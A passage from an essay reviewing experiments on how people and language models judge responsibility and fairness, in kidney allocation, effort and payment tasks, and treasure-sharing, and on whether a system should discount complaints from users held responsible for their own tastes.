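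The result also held when Andre described more familiar situations than small payments for dull work. In one, a black employee does not work hard for a promotion because a racist boss would never grant it. 81% of respondents considered these circumstances unfair, but 96% considered the unequal outcome fair. In another, a person who grew up poor had few reasons to make an effort, and the figures were 73% and 82%.

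These experiments concern effort, and people may be more forgiving about tastes. Someone who blames a worker for completing few tasks might not blame a user for loving ornate prose. But most of Andre's spectators struggled to judge what a worker would have done in other circumstances, and that judgment would be harder for tastes. A worker's output under different pay rates is easy to imagine and even to test, but hardly anyone could predict which books Cal would love after a different childhood.

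### Language models as judges

Human labels are expensive, so a developer might ask a language model to sort complaints instead. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave several models from 2024 and 2025 the 28 comparisons from the kidney exchange study. The models agreed with people about the two most and two least deserving profiles but often combined the characteristics differently. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but many models did the reverse. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' age and health. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

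People's answers also varied far more than a model's repeated answers did. In a separate set of 14 comparisons, 17% of human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. A model that labelled thousands of complaints would therefore apply one view of responsibility almost every time, and people could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy.

Training on human decisions brings models closer to human judgments. Dickerson and colleagues trained models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten further decisions from the same people. The accuracy of one model, Qwen-3-14B, rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the trained models learned to do so too, but over 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice, and they missed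 more than three quarters of the cases where the person had flipped one. A filter would need to recognize unclear cases, because it should leave them alone.

Training of this kind also teaches a model to repeat people's choices, whatever the reasons behind them. If participants marked heavy drinkers down partly for medical reasons and partly out of blame, the trained model would mark them down too, and its accuracy score would not show that both motives were involved.

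### Responsible, but not to be penalised

Hosseini and colleagues tested 19 versions of twelve models released between December 2024 and April 2026, running some models both with and without extended reasoning. Models and people gave almost identical average ratings of patients' responsibility for their harmful behaviour (4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale). The models held patients slightly less responsible than people did for the resulting disease (3.76 against 3.94) and for missing out on the kidney (3.37 against 3.56).

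When the models had to decide who should get the kidney, the agreement disappeared.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Most common decision | Patient A, with no harmful habit (67.6%) | Decide at random (82.6%) |
| Agreement that deciding by past behaviour is unfair, out of 7 | 3.9 | 5.6 |

Hosseini and colleagues read the written reasoning of models that rated a patient as highly responsible and then chose at random. In most cases the model acknowledged the responsibility but set it aside in the name of fairness or equal treatment, so it had not simply failed to connect the rating with the choice. For most of the models that allowed the comparison, extended reasoning raised the responsibility ratings but did not make the models more likely to act on them.

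Their position is close to Anderson's view of the smoker with lung cancer, but there are exceptions. Llama 4 Scout gave the kidney to Patient A almost every time, and GPT-5.4-mini chose Patient B in about a fifth of trials, a choice hardly any people made.

The models were also much more sensitive than people to whether Patient B could have known about the risk, and assigned far less responsibility and fault when B had no access to that information. Versions without extended reasoning chose Patient A 37.4% of the time when B had known about the danger and 12.6% when B could not have known. This made the models' judgments more luck egalitarian than those of the human participants, at least by Cohen's standard.

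Models had rarely chosen to flip a coin in the comparisons that Dickerson and colleagues used. Hosseini and colleagues also tried that wording, but it didn't explain the difference. They attribute the difference to the fact that patients in the newer experiment were identical except for their behaviour. A model that gives behaviour no weight then has no other basis for choosing. In the older comparisons, patients could also differ in age or number of dependents, which gave the models other grounds for a decision.

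A model might well answer yes when asked whether Eli is responsible for disliking plain prose, but might answer no when asked whether Eli's dissatisfaction should count for less. The two prompts would produce very different filters from the same complaints, so a developer who chose one would be taking a side on a question that divides Cohen and Anderson. Checking the model's labels against people's wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because the labels could match almost perfectly on the first question.

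Each version took every test ten times, and on a typical question a model gave its most common answer in 63% to 84% of repetitions. Hosseini and colleagues therefore compare averages across versions instead of treating the ten answers as independent opinions from ten judges.

The form of the question affects other judgments about fairness too. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models to divide goods among people who valued them differently. When the models had to propose a division, they allowed much more inequality than human participants did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal option when they could pick from a list.

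More capable models do not necessarily judge more like people. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models and 150 people a share of some treasure and asked whether they found it acceptable or would rather swap it for someone else's. The models matched individual people's answers 55% to 67% of the time, and Phi-4, a small open model, matched them better than the advanced reasoning models did. Neither of these two studies varied whether anyone was responsible for having less, and Han and colleagues note that they did not test ideas of fairness based on need or merit.

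### Complaints about the system itself

The judges in these experiments considered coins, kidneys, wages and treasure, and none considered dissatisfaction with an AI system's own behaviour. People disapprove of free riding and heavy drinking for reasons that don't apply to a love of ornate prose, so their willingness to penalise a smoker is weak evidence about how they would treat Cal. The stakes also differ, since someone who would not let a patient die over a past habit might still let a user put up with plain answers.

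Unlike a kidney algorithm, the system can also be a cause of the dissatisfaction. Hosseini and colleagues came closest to testing this with an extra condition in which an AI agent had wrongly told Patient B that the habit was safe for the kidneys. The models excused B about as readily as when B had never had access to the facts, and it made almost no difference whether the bad advice came from an AI or a person. There are no human answers to compare with these. The condition also leaves out the conflict of interest a developer's model would have in judging whether the developer's own product is to blame.

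Andre's method could fill much of the gap. Researchers could describe to judges two users who give the same low ratings to the same answers, and a third who is easy to please, then ask how to divide twelve units of effort among the three. Some judges would read that one of the two low raters had trained himself to dislike plain prose, others would read that the chatbot had encouraged him to, and others would read what he would have preferred without the encouragement. The divisions would show whether people want a responsibility filter and whether they would apply it to tastes the system had helped to create. In a separate trial, researchers would have to train a model with the filter and measure how satisfied all three users were afterwards.
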